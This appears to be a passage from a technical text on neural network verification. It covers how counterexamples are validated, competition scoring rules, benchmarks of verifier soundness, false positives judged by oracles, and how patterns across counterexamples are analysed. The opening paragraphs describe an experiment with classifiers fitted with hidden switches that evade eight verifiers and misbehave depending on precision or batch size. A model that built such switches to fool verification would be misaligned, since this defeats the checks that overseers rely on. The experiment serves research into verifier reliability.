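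An experiment by Szász and colleagues shows how much the deployment environment can matter. They took a classifier of handwritten digits and added neurons that sum a fixed list of numbers, much like the sums above. The sum depends on the precision or the order of the additions, and it determines whether the classifier gives normal or wrong answers. On a graphics processor, one of these networks labelled 98.11 per cent of the test images correctly when it received them in batches of ten, but only 0.11 per cent when it received them one at a time.

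They then ran eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the first 100 test images. Every configuration missed the switch that responds to precision, even though it ruins the classifier in an ordinary 32-bit or 64-bit deployment. Every configuration also missed the hardest of the three switches that respond to order, although that switch never went off in the eight environments they tried. These verifiers correctly bound the network as a mathematical function, but the deployed program computes a slightly different function, so the proofs do not necessarily hold for it, even if the verification is done in exact arithmetic.

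These networks were built to deceive a verifier, and the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces anything similar. In most networks the discrepancies should be tiny and matter only where the margin is close to zero. The result is more troubling for proofs than for counterexamples, since one can replay a counterexample but not a proof. Szász and colleagues found that bounds are reliable for a deployed program if the verifier follows the program's exact order of operations, precision and rounding. That requires an environment that always computes in the same way. On graphics processors, the order of additions can vary from run to run, so it is worth replaying a counterexample with a small margin several times, with different batch sizes.

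A simpler safeguard is to require a larger violation. The verifier can search the maintenance network for f at or below −0.001 instead of f below 0, because no plausible rounding error will reverse a violation of that size. The corner (0.7, 0.7, 0.8), where f is −0.18, is well below this threshold. The search will miss real violations between −0.001 and 0, so this setting suits collecting counterexamples better than a final proof.

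### How the verification competition validates counterexamples

The annual verification competition (VNN-COMP) has to settle such questions for thousands of queries, most of which have no known answer in advance. Under the 2025 rules, described by Kaulen and colleagues, a correct answer of SAT or UNSAT earned 10 points and an incorrect one brought a 150-point penalty. If two tools disagreed, the tool that had answered SAT had to supply a valid counterexample for its answer to stand. The burden of proof was still on that tool in 2026.

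Tools were supposed to submit both the violating input and the network's output. Some outputs were missing, and others differed from what the organisers got when they ran the network themselves. The organisers therefore ignored all submitted outputs and judged each counterexample by running its input through ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for executing networks.

Even this left some cases open. The organisers found counterexamples that broke the property on one machine and met it on another, a problem they had not noticed in earlier years. They published two sets of results. One accepts a counterexample only if the replayed output actually breaks the property. The other allows a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, so an output that meets the property by less than a millionth still counts as a violation. The choice had a large effect on how many answers in the regular track counted as incorrect or lacked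 a valid counterexample:

| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 495 |

The more lenient rule produces more errors because, once a borderline counterexample counts as valid, every tool that answered UNSAT on the same query is marked wrong. For each tool, the increase in errors exactly equals the fall in its accepted UNSAT answers. SobolBox, whose UNSAT answers are guesses based on sampling, accounts for 382 of the 433 additional errors. The other 51 came from tools that normally compute bounds, and some of those UNSAT answers may be correct proofs of properties that hold by a margin of less than a millionth.

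The stricter rule is the better default for someone analysing a single network, because the deployed software is available and its output is what matters. Counterexamples with a margin within a millionth of zero are best kept on a separate list, because they show that the network is close to its limit but are of little use for explaining why it fails.

### Verifiers on problems with known answers

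Replaying a counterexample catches a false SAT but not a false UNSAT, because an UNSAT result comes with no counterexample to replay. To measure how often verifiers make either mistake, researchers have built queries with answers known in advance.

*SoundnessBench* tests verifiers on networks with planted counterexamples. Training pushed each network to misclassify the chosen points by a small margin and to classify the rest of the input box correctly. Adversarial attacks found none of the 206 points in the final benchmark, so a verifier has to use its proof procedure on these queries. Each query has a known counterexample, so any UNSAT answer is wrong.

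Two leading verifiers, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, gave false proofs on networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of values with its mean. When they split on the state of the units, each "proved" all ten queries on two of these networks. Both verifiers used the auto_LiRPA library to compute bounds. Its code assumed that neighbouring windows never overlap, and it gave wrong bounds without warning when they did. The developers corrected the error after receiving the test cases. Two verifiers that agree may therefore share a mistake, so checking a result with a second verifier is more useful if its underlying code is different.

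The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs, on two small vision transformers and one network with a smooth activation function. Its developers suspect the connection to an external solver, but nobody has established the cause. The 2024 version gave no false proofs, though it didn't support the transformers. PyRAT also gave no false proofs.

In most cases, the verifiers neither falsely proved the property nor found the planted point within the 100-second limit. PyRAT found none of the planted points, and on the plain convolutional networks no tool found more than a few per cent. The planted points are hard to find because they lie very close to correctly classified inputs. In the two networks where *SoundnessBench* measured this distance, it averaged 0.00026 and 0.00073, in boxes that extend 0.5 and 0.2 in each direction, respectively.

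Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, took the opposite approach with VeriStress-GT, a framework that generates queries with no counterexample. One construction uses pairs of ReLUs whose inputs are γ + a and γ − a, where a varies with the network's input and γ is a small positive constant. The two inputs always add up to 2γ, so at least one ReLU in each pair is active and the larger output is never below γ. But a verifier that approximates each ReLU separately cannot rule out the impossible case where both output zero. Its approximate margin can therefore fall below zero while the true margin stays positive, and this over-approximation makes a safe network look unsafe.

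Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on 225 such queries, for which UNSAT is the only right answer:

| Verifier | UNSAT | False SAT | Undecided | Error or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 2 | 23 | 12 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 0 | 25 | 40 |
| Marabou | 122 | 5 | 41 | 57 |
| nnenum | 102 | 1 | 45 | 77 |

Leaving out the last column, the verifiers returned eight false counterexamples in 939 runs, a rate below 1 per cent, on queries that Troxell and colleagues designed to be difficult. They attribute many of the eight to numerical tolerances. For one group of queries, they calculated the exact perturbation at which the network first fails and made the box 99.9 per cent of that size. Several verifiers returned false SAT answers on these queries.

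The 225 labels are not equally certain. The labels for the 31 queries in this group depend on an optimisation solver, which has its own tolerances, and some of these queries have boxes that reach more than 99.9 per cent of the limit. Another 22 labels, for polynomial networks, rest on a numerical search that found no violation from 50 starting points. The other 172 follow from mathematical arguments about how the networks are built.

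A more serious error appeared when Troxell and colleagues made the box slightly too large, so that a counterexample did exist. A verifier for a ten-class classifier has to check whether any of the nine wrong classes can score higher than the right one. In a preliminary step, one popular open-source verifier checked the wrong classes in turn but returned only the result for the last one. If an earlier class could score higher than the right one and the last could not, the verifier wrongly returned UNSAT. The developers have since fixed this too.

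An UNSAT answer that matters therefore needs its own test. One simple test is to enlarge the box until it is known to contain a counterexample, then check whether the verifier reports SAT. For the maintenance network, a verifier that proves the property at ε = 0.2 should find a violation at ε = 0.3. This test would have exposed the error with the last class in many cases, but it gives little evidence about mistakes that depend on a particular box.

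### Would an expert call it a fault?

A successful replay establishes that the network breaks the property. Whether that is a fault depends on which outputs are acceptable for the input, and whoever or whatever answers that question is the oracle. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, define an oracle for image classifiers as a function O that assigns every image a set of one or more acceptable labels. It returns a set because some images really do look like more than one thing. For a counterexample x′ to which the network gives the label N(x′):

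- if N(x′) is not in O(x′), the counterexample is a true positive, meaning a real fault;
- if N(x′) is in O(x′), it is a false positive.

In one example, α,β-CROWN altered a handwritten 0 until the network classified it as a 6. The altered image does resemble a 6, so the oracle accepts both labels and the counterexample is a false positive. In another, the network classified an altered 1 as a 3, which is a real fault because the image is still plainly a 1. The usual robustness property can't separate these cases, because it requires the original label everywhere in the box.

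People can't review thousands of images by hand, so Afzal and colleagues used other classifiers in place of the expert. They used nine for MNIST and thirteen for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They accepted a label if at least three of the nine, or four of the thirteen, predicted it. If no label got enough votes, they lowered the threshold one vote at a time, and if it reached one, they accepted the label with the highest confidence.

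Afzal and colleagues searched for counterexamples in three networks for each collection, with about 1,000 images per network and two values of ε for MNIST. They then reviewed the results for one network from each collection by hand. The rates in this table come from their counts:

| Counterexamples | Judged by | False positives | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, smallest network, ε = 0.03 | Classifiers | 48 | 695 | 6.9% |
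| MNIST, all networks, both values of ε | Classifiers | 190 | 3,320 | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-10, base network | Classifiers | 12 | 615 | 2.0% |
| CIFAR-10, all networks | Classifiers | 75 | 2,231 | 3.4% |
| MNIST, smallest network, ε = 0.03 | People | 79 | 695 | 11.4% |
| CIFAR-10, base network | People | 35 | 615 | 5.7% |

The paper reports rates of 6.9 and 1.95 per cent for the two collections, but each figure covers only one network, and the MNIST figure covers only one value of ε. Across all networks, the gap between the collections is much smaller. The paper also reports 12.86 per cent for the manual review of MNIST, but its counts give 79 of 695, or 11.4 per cent, which is consistent with the 88.63 per cent of true positives it reports.

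On these figures, a human reviewer judged that about one counterexample in nine for the small MNIST network was not a fault. This proportion is specific to the collection and to ε. The classifiers' false-positive rate for this network was lower at ε = 0.05 (5.6 per cent) than at 0.03, although a larger box lets the verifier alter an image more and so might be expected to turn more images into something else. Perhaps the rate fell because the larger box also allows many more real faults.

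### Excluding the acceptable labels from the query

Instead of sorting counterexamples afterwards, one can change the property so that the verifier looks only for outputs that no one would accept. Afzal and colleagues first collect the set A of labels that the classifiers accept for the original image. The ordinary margin compares the original label with its strongest competitor. The new margin compares the best acceptable label with the best unacceptable one:

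m = (highest score among labels in A) − (highest score among labels outside A)

For an image of a 7 that could pass for a 1, A contains both labels. The ordinary query returned an image that the network read as a 1, while the changed query returned an image that it read as an 8, which is much harder to defend.

On the small MNIST network with ε = 0.03, the changed query gave 682 counterexamples. Human reviewers judged 22 (3.2 per cent) to be false positives, compared with 11.4 per cent for the original query. The number of proofs rose from 294 to 307, with the same four timeouts, so 13 images had counterexamples only because the original property was too strict. The results for the two deeper networks cover different numbers of images before and after the change, so a similar comparison would be unreliable.

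False positives remain because the query's labels come from the original image, while the judgement concerns the altered one. An image that is clearly a 0 may have only one acceptable label but resemble a 6 after the perturbation. The changed query can also miss faults. If A contains both 1 and 7 and the altered image is unmistakably a 7, the query won't detect the mistake when a network calls it a 1. Relaxing the property therefore reduces false alarms but misses some faults, and Afzal and colleagues measured only the false alarms.

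### Why classifiers are a weak substitute for an expert

The manual review also shows how well the classifiers worked as an oracle. Of the 48 MNIST counterexamples that they labelled false positives, reviewers judged 13 to be real faults. Of the 647 that they labelled faults, reviewers judged 44 to be false positives. The classifiers therefore identified only 35 of the 79 false positives. On CIFAR-10 they identified 8 of 35 false positives.

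Overall, the thirteen classifiers agreed with the reviewers 91.8 per cent of the time on MNIST and 95.0 per cent on CIFAR-10. Calling every counterexample a fault would have given 88.6 and 94.3 per cent agreement, so the classifiers improved on that by only 3.2 percentage points on MNIST and 0.7 on CIFAR-10.

Networks trained for the same task often share weaknesses, so an image that fools one may well fool others. All the classifiers in this experiment came from one public repository, and they are the same kind of system as the networks they were used to judge. If a perturbation misleads three of the nine classifiers, the wrong label becomes "acceptable" and a real fault disappears from the list. This is most likely to happen with faults that many networks share. A better stand-in would be a system with different training data and a different design, but it would need the same comparison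 with human judgement before anyone relied on it.

Afzal and colleagues did the human review themselves and report no second reviewer or measure of agreement, which matters because the images are by definition hard to read. It would also be better to show reviewers each image without the network's label, because someone who knows that the network answered "6" will more easily see a 6 in the image.

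Classifiers can still help decide which counterexamples an expert should see first. The expert then has to sample both the counterexamples labelled as faults and those dismissed, because most of the false positives were among those labelled as faults. An expert who reviewed only the 48 dismissed MNIST images would have found 13 real faults but left 44 false positives labelled as faults.

### Four verdicts

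"Fault" and "no fault" are too coarse for deciding what to do next. Besides a mistake in the network or in the property, a violation may concern an input that can never occur, or one for which there is no agreed answer. Take the most-violating counterexample for the maintenance network, (0.7, 0.7, 0.8), where f is −0.18 and the network calls for an inspection that the property forbids. The engineer responsible for the machine might give any of these answers:

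| Verdict | What the engineer might say | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Network wrong | The machine runs safely at these readings, so an inspection is a waste | The network |
| Property wrong | Raised vibration and temperature together do deserve an inspection | The property |
| Input impossible | The air around a machine this hot is never that humid | The input set |
| Ambiguous | Some of us would inspect it and some wouldn't | The property, to accept either output |

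"Property wrong" is a plausible verdict here. The box came from letting each reading drift by 0.3 independently, and nobody considered what it means when vibration and temperature both rise by that much. If so, training the network to satisfy the property would make the network worse, because it would learn to ignore a machine that is shaking and overheating.

The engineer's objection can also become a new requirement, for example that an inspection is due whenever vibration and temperature are both at least 0.6. Removing those inputs from the old property eliminates about three quarters of the failure region. The rest still has to be judged, including (0.7, 0.55, 0.8), where f is −0.03. The new requirement also has counterexamples. At (0.6, 0.6, 0.5), f is 0.05 and the network's output does not trigger an inspection. This input satisfies the original property but is a missed inspection under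 the new requirement.

If the input is impossible, the analyst should narrow the input set and run the verifier again, since other violations may remain. Limiting humidity to 0.5 for hot machines removes the corner, but (0.7, 0.7, 0.5) still gives −0.15, which is a violation. The analyst should also check whether the sensors could report the input even if the machine can never be in that state. For example, a broken humidity sensor can report 0.8 in dry air, and the network receives only the reading. If that can happen, the input should stay in the set, or the system needs a separate check for implausible readings.

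Ambiguity is more likely near the edge of the failure region, for example at (0.7, 0.6, 0.5), where f is −0.05. More information, such as how long the readings have been high, may settle which output is correct. If it doesn't, the property should accept both outputs, as in the changed query of Afzal and colleagues, and the point should not serve as a training example with a definite label. Any failure count should list ambiguous cases separately, because counting them as faults makes the network look worse than the experts can justify, and leaving them out hides how much of the input set lacks a clear answer.

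## Finding patterns across a set of counterexamples

One confirmed counterexample proves that the network has a fault. An analyst has to compare many counterexamples to learn what kind of inputs the fault affects, and can do so only if the records hold the same details for each one.

### What to record

These are the records for two counterexamples of the maintenance network:

| | Early-exit counterexample | Most-violating counterexample |
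|---|---|---|
| Base input (v, t, h) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.4, 0.5) |
| Class at the base input | No inspection | No inspection |
| Signed change in each feature | (+0.3, +0.2, 0) | (+0.3, +0.3, +0.3) |
| Margin | −0.05 | −0.18 |
| Smallest breaking ε | 0.2143 | 0.2143 |

The signed change is the counterexample minus the base input. The sign matters because a failure that follows a rise in temperature probably has a different cause from one that follows a fall. The unit also matters because some tools express changes as percentages of the original value, so a reading of zero can never change and large readings can change the most.

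For a classifier with many classes, Troxell and colleagues also define a separate margin for each wrong class. An analyst who records all of these margins can see which wrong class scored higher than the correct one and which others came close.

The smallest breaking ε is a property of the base input, so it is the same in both columns. For the maintenance network, the lowest score in the box is 0.45 − 2.1ε once ε is at least 0.1, so the smallest breaking ε is about 0.2143, where this score reaches 0. For larger networks, the analyst has to narrow it down with repeated queries. The record should then include both the largest ε that the verifier proved safe and the smallest at which it found a violation, because timeouts can leave a wide gap between them.

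It also helps to record which search produced each counterexample, because search order can itself create patterns. The expert's verdict is useful too, because a pattern among false positives is more informative about the property than about the network.

### Counting by class and by direction

To compare classes, the analyst should calculate the share of correctly classified base inputs in each class that have at least one counterexample at a given ε. Comparing the number of counterexamples can mislead, because a single base input close to the decision boundary can yield thousands, so a few such inputs could make a whole class look fragile.

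The simplest way to summarise changes in features is to count how often each one rises or falls. In a uniform sample from the failure region of the maintenance network, vibration and temperature rise in every counterexample, while humidity rises in 60 per cent. Each reading rises in half of the whole box, so these figures should be compared with 50 per cent. With a sample of 100, a 60 to 40 split is only just distinguishable from chance.

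Averages also show the size of the change. In the same uniform sample, the mean change is about +0.25 for vibration, +0.25 for temperature and +0.04 for humidity. But an average can hide two separate faults. If half the failures followed a rise in temperature and half followed a fall, the mean change would be close to zero. Clustering avoids this by grouping counterexamples with similar changes, so the analyst can summarise each group separately.

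Principal component analysis is another common tool, but its results are easy to misread here. It finds the direction in which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. For the maintenance network, the first component is almost exactly humidity and accounts for about 92 per cent of the variance. The points spread out along humidity because the network fails at almost any humidity, so the large variance does not mean that humidity drives the failures. The last component, with about 2 per cent of the variance, is close to the sum of vibration and temperature, which is high in every violation.

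The components with the least variance deserve the most attention when the aim is to find what counterexamples have in common. It also helps to compare each feature's variance in the failure region with its variance in the whole input set. Humidity keeps 96 per cent of its variance in the failure region, while vibration and temperature each keep less than 5 per cent. This shows that the failure depends on vibration and temperature, but it doesn't show whether either could cause the failure alone.

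### FANNet: patterns in a leukemia classifier

*FANNet* (Naseer, Minhas and colleagues, 2019) was an early attempt to learn about a network from its counterexamples. The network distinguished two types of leukemia, acute lymphoblastic (ALL) and acute myeloid (AML). The dataset had 38 training samples and 34 test samples, each with 7,129 genetic attributes, and the network used the five most informative. It had 20 hidden units and correctly classified all the training samples and 32 of the 34 test samples (94 per cent).

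They used nuXmv, a model checker, which is a program that searches the possible states of a system for one that breaks a rule. The procedure was a loop:

1. Take a correctly classified test sample and a wide noise range.
2. Ask nuXmv for a set of percentage changes to the inputs, all within the range, that makes the network misclassify the sample.
3. If nuXmv finds one, save it as a counterexample, reduce the range and ask again.
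4. If nuXmv proves that none exists, record the range as the sample's noise tolerance and go to the next sample.

No sample failed with noise of ±11 per cent or less, so Naseer and colleagues took this as the network's tolerance. The figure comes from the most fragile sample, and some others kept their classification even with 50 per cent noise. The proof covers only whole percentages, which for five noisy inputs means 23⁵, or about 6.4 million, combinations from −11 to +11 per cent. The figure also applies only to these 32 samples, so the next patient's sample could well have a lower tolerance.

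AML samples were also more likely to fail than ALL samples. About 70 per cent of the training samples were ALL, and Naseer and colleagues concluded that this imbalance had biased the network. None of the counterexamples had positive noise at input i5, while at i2 positive noise was more common than negative. The team suggested that a laboratory could use such findings to decide which attributes to measure most precisely.

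The explanation for the class difference is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. With only two classes, the smaller one would be the more fragile half the time by chance. The finding about i5 has a different weakness, because it rests only on the counterexamples that nuXmv happened to return. Naseer and colleagues acknowledge in general terms that they wanted to explore the network's properties and did not search exhaustively for counterexamples. The proof in step 4 covers the final noise range, but the counterexamples come from wider ranges.

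### What a larger collection changed

FANNet was slow because it treated every combination of noise values as a separate state. For a heart-disease classifier with four noisy inputs and noise up to ±10 per cent, this meant 388,963 states. *Scaling Model Checking for DNN Analysis via State-Space Reduction and Input Segmentation* (Naseer, Hasan and Shafique, 2023) presents a successor, FANNet+, which reduced these to three states by representing the noise symbolically and merging states that lead to the same classification.

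FANNet+ was up to 8,000 times faster and could handle networks with about 80 times as many parameters. For the largest, the ACAS Xu aircraft-advisory networks, it fixed some inputs at random values and searched over the others, so it could find violations but not prove that there were none. It ran out of time on many of the queries that Marabou proved safe.

Because FANNet+ is faster, it also found many more counterexamples for the leukemia network within a five-minute limit, which led to a correction of one earlier finding. With noise of up to 40 per cent, FANNet still found no failures with positive noise at i5, but FANNet+ found some. They were rare, so the tendency was real, but the network could still fail with positive noise at that input.

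The class pattern was more consistent, and even with large noise the network rarely misclassified ALL samples as AML. But the heart-disease classifier also failed more often in one class than in the other, although its training data did not have the same imbalance. Naseer and colleagues regard this bias as moderate and consider the result consistent with their explanation. The result also suggests that something other than class size can make one class more sensitive to noise, which matters for methods such as UnbiasedNets that try to correct the bias by changing the training data.

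### Turning a pattern into a query

If a pattern is absent from a set of counterexamples, this suggests, but does not prove, that none of the network's counterexamples have it. Even if none of 100 randomly drawn counterexamples has positive noise at i5, up to 3 per cent of all counterexamples could still have it, at 95 per cent confidence. This limit does not apply to solver output, because the sample is not random.

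A verifier can test the hypothesis directly. The analyst keeps the property and the ranges of the other inputs, restricts i5 to positive noise and asks for a proof:

- UNSAT proves the pattern for that sample and noise range.
- SAT refutes it, and the new counterexample is an exception worth studying.
- A timeout leaves it open.

The original claim was about all 32 samples, so it needs 32 proofs, one for each sample. FANNet+ found exceptions with noise of up to 40 per cent, so at least one query over that range must return SAT. The analyst could then reduce the range until all the queries return UNSAT. Comparing that limit with the tolerance for negative noise at i5 would be more precise than the claim "rarely fails with positive noise".

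The restricted range needs a lower limit clearly above zero, such as +1 per cent. ReLU networks are continuous, so a tiny change in the input has only a tiny effect on the margin. If a sample fails clearly with i5 unchanged, it will also fail with i5 raised by a millionth of a per cent. That counterexample would formally refute the hypothesis, but the analyst would learn nothing from it about the effect of i5.

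The maintenance network shows how two equally regular patterns can turn out differently. Suppose the analyst has only most-violating counterexamples from many boxes, and temperature and humidity rise in all of them. This suggests two hypotheses about the box around (0.4, 0.4, 0.5):

| Hypothesis | Restricted query | Lowest score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures need a rise in temperature | t from 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.12 | UNSAT |
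| Failures need a rise in humidity | h from 0.2 to 0.5 | −0.15 | SAT |

The first pattern is a fact about the network, while the second comes from how the solver searches. The analyst can make the first more precise by raising the upper limit on temperature until the proof fails. It fails just above 0.52, so every violation in the box has a temperature reading more than 0.12 above the base value. This statement is much more useful to a domain expert than a list of points.

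Restricted queries are usually easier to solve than the original one. *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* (2019) argues that the size of the input space affects how much computation an analysis needs more than the size of the network does. The experiments used classifiers for census data and added conditions on the input one at a time. A limit on age left half of the input space, and adding four more conditions, on race, type of employer, marital status and occupation, left only 0.009 per cent. Similarly, restricting the noise at one input to positive values removes about half of the box.

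The number of base inputs is harder to reduce, because most verifiers check one box at a time even when many are similar. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats all the boxes as one problem and aims to minimise the total time needed to check them.

### How much change each input tolerates

FANNet's ±11 per cent describes only the weakest of 32 samples, and the full list of breaking points contains much more information. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, collected such lists for 12 MNIST networks, using the first 100 training and first 100 test images but excluding those that each network misclassified. For each remaining image, they looked for the critical ε, the largest perturbation at which the verifier can prove that the classification stays correct. The smallest breaking ε lies just above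 it.

They searched a grid of 200 values from 0.001 to 0.399, running two queries at once. Because the boxes are nested, the answer to one query sometimes determined the answer to the other, which they then cancelled. The search averaged about 12 queries and 1.9 hours per image, compared with 2.7 hours when running one query at a time, but it used about 25 per cent more processor time.

The lists show that a single value of ε is a poor basis for comparing networks, because the better network at one value can be the worse one at another. At ε = 0.012, a common choice in research, one network kept the right classification for all of its training images and another for 93 per cent. At ε = 0.04, the first did so for 49 per cent and the second for 66 per cent.

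For 11 of the 12 networks, a statistical test did not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. Under this distribution, fairly small perturbations cause the network to misclassify most images, but a few images tolerate much larger ones. Those few raise the average, so the median and the lowest values describe the risk better. Bosman and colleagues hope to use this regular shape to judge a network from a limited number of images.

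Their own check gives this hope some support. For five networks they drew 400 further training images, and the new distributions did not differ significantly from the old ones. However, the log-normal shape no longer passed the test for the 400 images. Bosman and colleagues attribute this to how the test behaves with large samples of values from a grid. But larger samples also reveal departures from the log-normal shape that 100 images are too few to show, so it seems safer to use the measured distribution than the fitted curve, particularly for the most fragile inputs.

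The lists also show how much fragility depends on the image and how much on the network. The rank correlation between two networks, which would be 1 if the images failed in the same order in both, averaged 0.55 for training images and 0.39 for test images, and ranged from 0.13 to 0.82 across individual pairs. An image that fails early in one network therefore often fails early in another, but there are many exceptions. When an input is fragile in only one of several networks, it makes sense to look for the cause in that network first.

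Timeouts limit the method to fairly easy networks. In the main MNIST experiment, timeouts or other errors widened the gap between the proven and the breaking value for only 61 of 2,301 combinations of image and network. For the traffic-sign networks, the same happened for 25 to 100 per cent of the test images. On CIFAR-10, no query succeeded for 19 to 62 per cent of the images. The distributions for these networks are too uncertain to draw conclusions about their shape.

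A single critical ε also gives every feature the same range, which can hide large differences between them. In the maintenance network, the smallest ε that causes a violation is 0.2143 when it applies to all three readings. But if vibration and temperature may each change by up to 0.2, humidity can take any value from 0 to 1 without a violation. *VeNuS* uses a verifier to find a separate range for each feature. Its neighbourhoods were on average 1.28 times as wide as those with a single ε, and the differences between the ranges show which features the network is less sensitive to.

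### Fragile classes in balanced data

Researchers can also use robustness distributions to test FANNet's explanation of class differences on more than two classes. In *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, Bosman, Münz and colleagues compared the critical ε between digits in three MNIST networks, using 100 training images and 100 test images of each digit. Most pairs of digits differed significantly. In one network, test accuracy was between 96.8 and 99.0 per cent for every digit, so accuracy alone gave little sign of these differences.

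The robustness ranking of the digits also changed from one network to another. One digit could be more robust in the first network than in the second, while another was less robust. Class sizes alone can't explain this, since they are the same for every network trained on MNIST. Unequal failure rates are therefore a reason to examine the training data, but they don't prove that the smaller class simply needs more samples.

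They also asked how far an image of a 9 can change before the network reads it as one particular other digit. The answer differed significantly between many of the target digits. This matters when some mistakes are worse than others. If a car reads a 130 km/h speed-limit sign as 120, the problem is small, but reading it as a stop sign could cause a crash. For such applications, the analyst should count failures by the class the network predicted as well as by the correct class.

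### Patterns in photographs

Signed changes are hard to interpret when the features are pixels. An engineer couldn't tell from a list of 100,000 brightness changes that the network has trouble with green cars. In *SEFAR*, Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026) look for patterns in the features people use to describe a scene. Their tool, SeFaR, starts from a written requirement, for example that a self-driving car must not accelerate when another vehicle is within 10 metres ahead in the same lane. A domain expert then lists features that should make no difference, such as the colour and type of the vehicle in front.

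SeFaR then works in rounds. For each feature, an image-editing model makes ten altered versions of each of 100 photographs on which the network behaves correctly. The tool runs the network on these 1,000 images and saves each failure under that feature, paired with its original. A vision-language model then describes the differences between the images in each pair. Its wording can vary, for example "Blue" for one pair and "Dark Blue" for another, so the tool clusters descriptions with similar meanings. The largest clusters become more specific features for the next round. In the driving example, the search went from "colour" to blue, green and teal, which was not on the expert's list.

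The results differed widely between features:

| Change | Share of tests that failed |
|---|---|
| Vehicle in front becomes green | 39.7% |
| Vehicle in front becomes blue | 11.3% |
| Vehicle in front becomes a truck | 10.5% |
| Dust storm on Mars (rock detector) | 2.4% |
| Strong winds or sun glare on Mars (rock detector) | 0% |

On average, 16.3 per cent of the tests failed. The second round is important because the size of a cluster can be misleading. Blue accounted for 69 per cent of the image pairs in the clustering example, yet only 11.3 per cent of the tests failed when SeFaR changed the colour to blue. For green, the failure rate was more than three times as high. The editing model may have chosen blue more often. Analysts usually want to know how often the network fails when a feature is present. To work this out, they need to count the successes as well, because a collection of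 failures only shows how common the feature is among failures.

Some of the failures may be spurious, because the requirement applies only if the altered photograph still shows a vehicle close ahead in the same lane. Automatic checks found that 91.3 per cent of the altered driving images still met the conditions of their requirements. The other 8.7 per cent could explain part of a failure rate as low as the 10.5 per cent for trucks, but hardly the 39.7 per cent for green vehicles. When Mozumder and colleagues inspected some of the rejected images, they judged that the checks had been too strict.

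Unlike the i5 pattern, SeFaR's findings also can't be turned into queries for a verifier. No formula describes every acceptable result of "Make the car green", and the image-editing model is far too large for any current verifier. The closest equivalent is to test the same change on a new set of photographs. The absence of failures in strong winds is therefore still a test result, and the 1,000 images behind it come from only 100 originals.

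## Testing whether a failure needs several features to change together

A counterexample often differs from its base input in every feature the verifier could change. The most-violating counterexample for the maintenance network raises vibration, temperature and humidity by 0.3 each, and one for an image classifier may alter every pixel. The list of changes is not evidence that the network fails only when many features change together, or that its features interact in some unstable way.

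The counterexample shows only that this particular combination breaks the property. The rise in humidity, for example, comes from how the solver searches, and lowers the score by only 0.03 after the other two readings have lowered it by 0.40. Features with no effect can end up at any value, because the query does not penalise changing them.

Failure at a small ε is not evidence of interaction either, because the separate effects of many features can add up. Features interact when the effect of changing one depends on the values of the others, which never happens in a linear model. Suppose a linear model has margin m at the base input and weight wᵢ on feature i. Changing that feature alone breaks the property once ε exceeds m/|wᵢ|, while changing all the features together can break it once ε exceeds m/Σ|wⱼ|. With 784 pixels of equal weight, the joint limit is 1/784 of the limit for one pixel.

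Whether a failure needs several features and whether those features interact are therefore separate questions, and they need different tests.

### Resetting features one at a time

The quickest test is to reset one feature of the counterexample to its base value and run the network again. If the input still breaks the property, the failure did not need that change, so the analyst leaves the feature at its base value and tries the next one. At (0.7, 0.7, 0.8), resetting humidity leaves f at −0.15, still a violation. Then resetting either vibration or temperature raises f to 0.15, which satisfies the property, so the failure needs both changes.

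If a violation survives resetting a feature to its base value, the failure does not need that feature to change, because the reset point is itself a counterexample with fewer changes. If the reset removes the violation, the change was needed in that counterexample, but it may not be needed when the other features take different values. For example, at (0.62, 0.62, 0.8), f is −0.02, and resetting any one of the three readings removes the violation. This point needs the rise in humidity, but the failure in general does not, since (0.7, 0.7, 0.5) breaks the property with humidity unchanged. To show that a set of features cannot cause a violation without changes to the others, the analyst needs to prove that the property holds over the sub-box in which those features take every value in their ranges and the rest stay at their base values.

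The order of the resets can matter too. With ε = 0.5, the worst corner is (0.9, 0.9, 1). Resetting only vibration or only temperature there still leaves a violation, but resetting both removes it. An analyst who resets them one after the other will conclude that the failure depends on whichever one they reset second. Boumazouza and colleagues state the general rule that two features can be "individually irrelevant yet jointly critical", so it is unsound to dismiss both based on separate checks.

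### Minimal change sets

A minimal change set is a set of features that can break the property when changed together, while no smaller part of it can. To find these sets, the analyst runs the verifier on the sub-box for each subset of features. For the maintenance network at ε = 0.3, the results are:

| Features free to change | Lowest f | Answer | Lowest f if the single drops added up |
|---|---|---|---|
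| Vibration | 0.15 | UNSAT | – |
| Temperature | 0.15 | UNSAT | – |
| Humidity | 0.22 | UNSAT | – |
| Vibration, humidity | 0.12 | UNSAT | 0.12 |
| Temperature, humidity | 0.12 | UNSAT | 0.12 |
| Vibration, temperature | −0.15 | SAT | 0.05 |
| All three | −0.18 | SAT | 0.02 |

The only minimal change set is vibration and temperature. The failure requires both to rise but doesn't require a change in humidity. An expert still has to decide whether an inspection is wrong when both have risen.

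The three queries for pairs would have been enough, because these sub-boxes are nested, like boxes with different values of ε. The SAT answer for vibration and temperature carries over to all three features, and the UNSAT answers for the other two pairs carry over to the single features.

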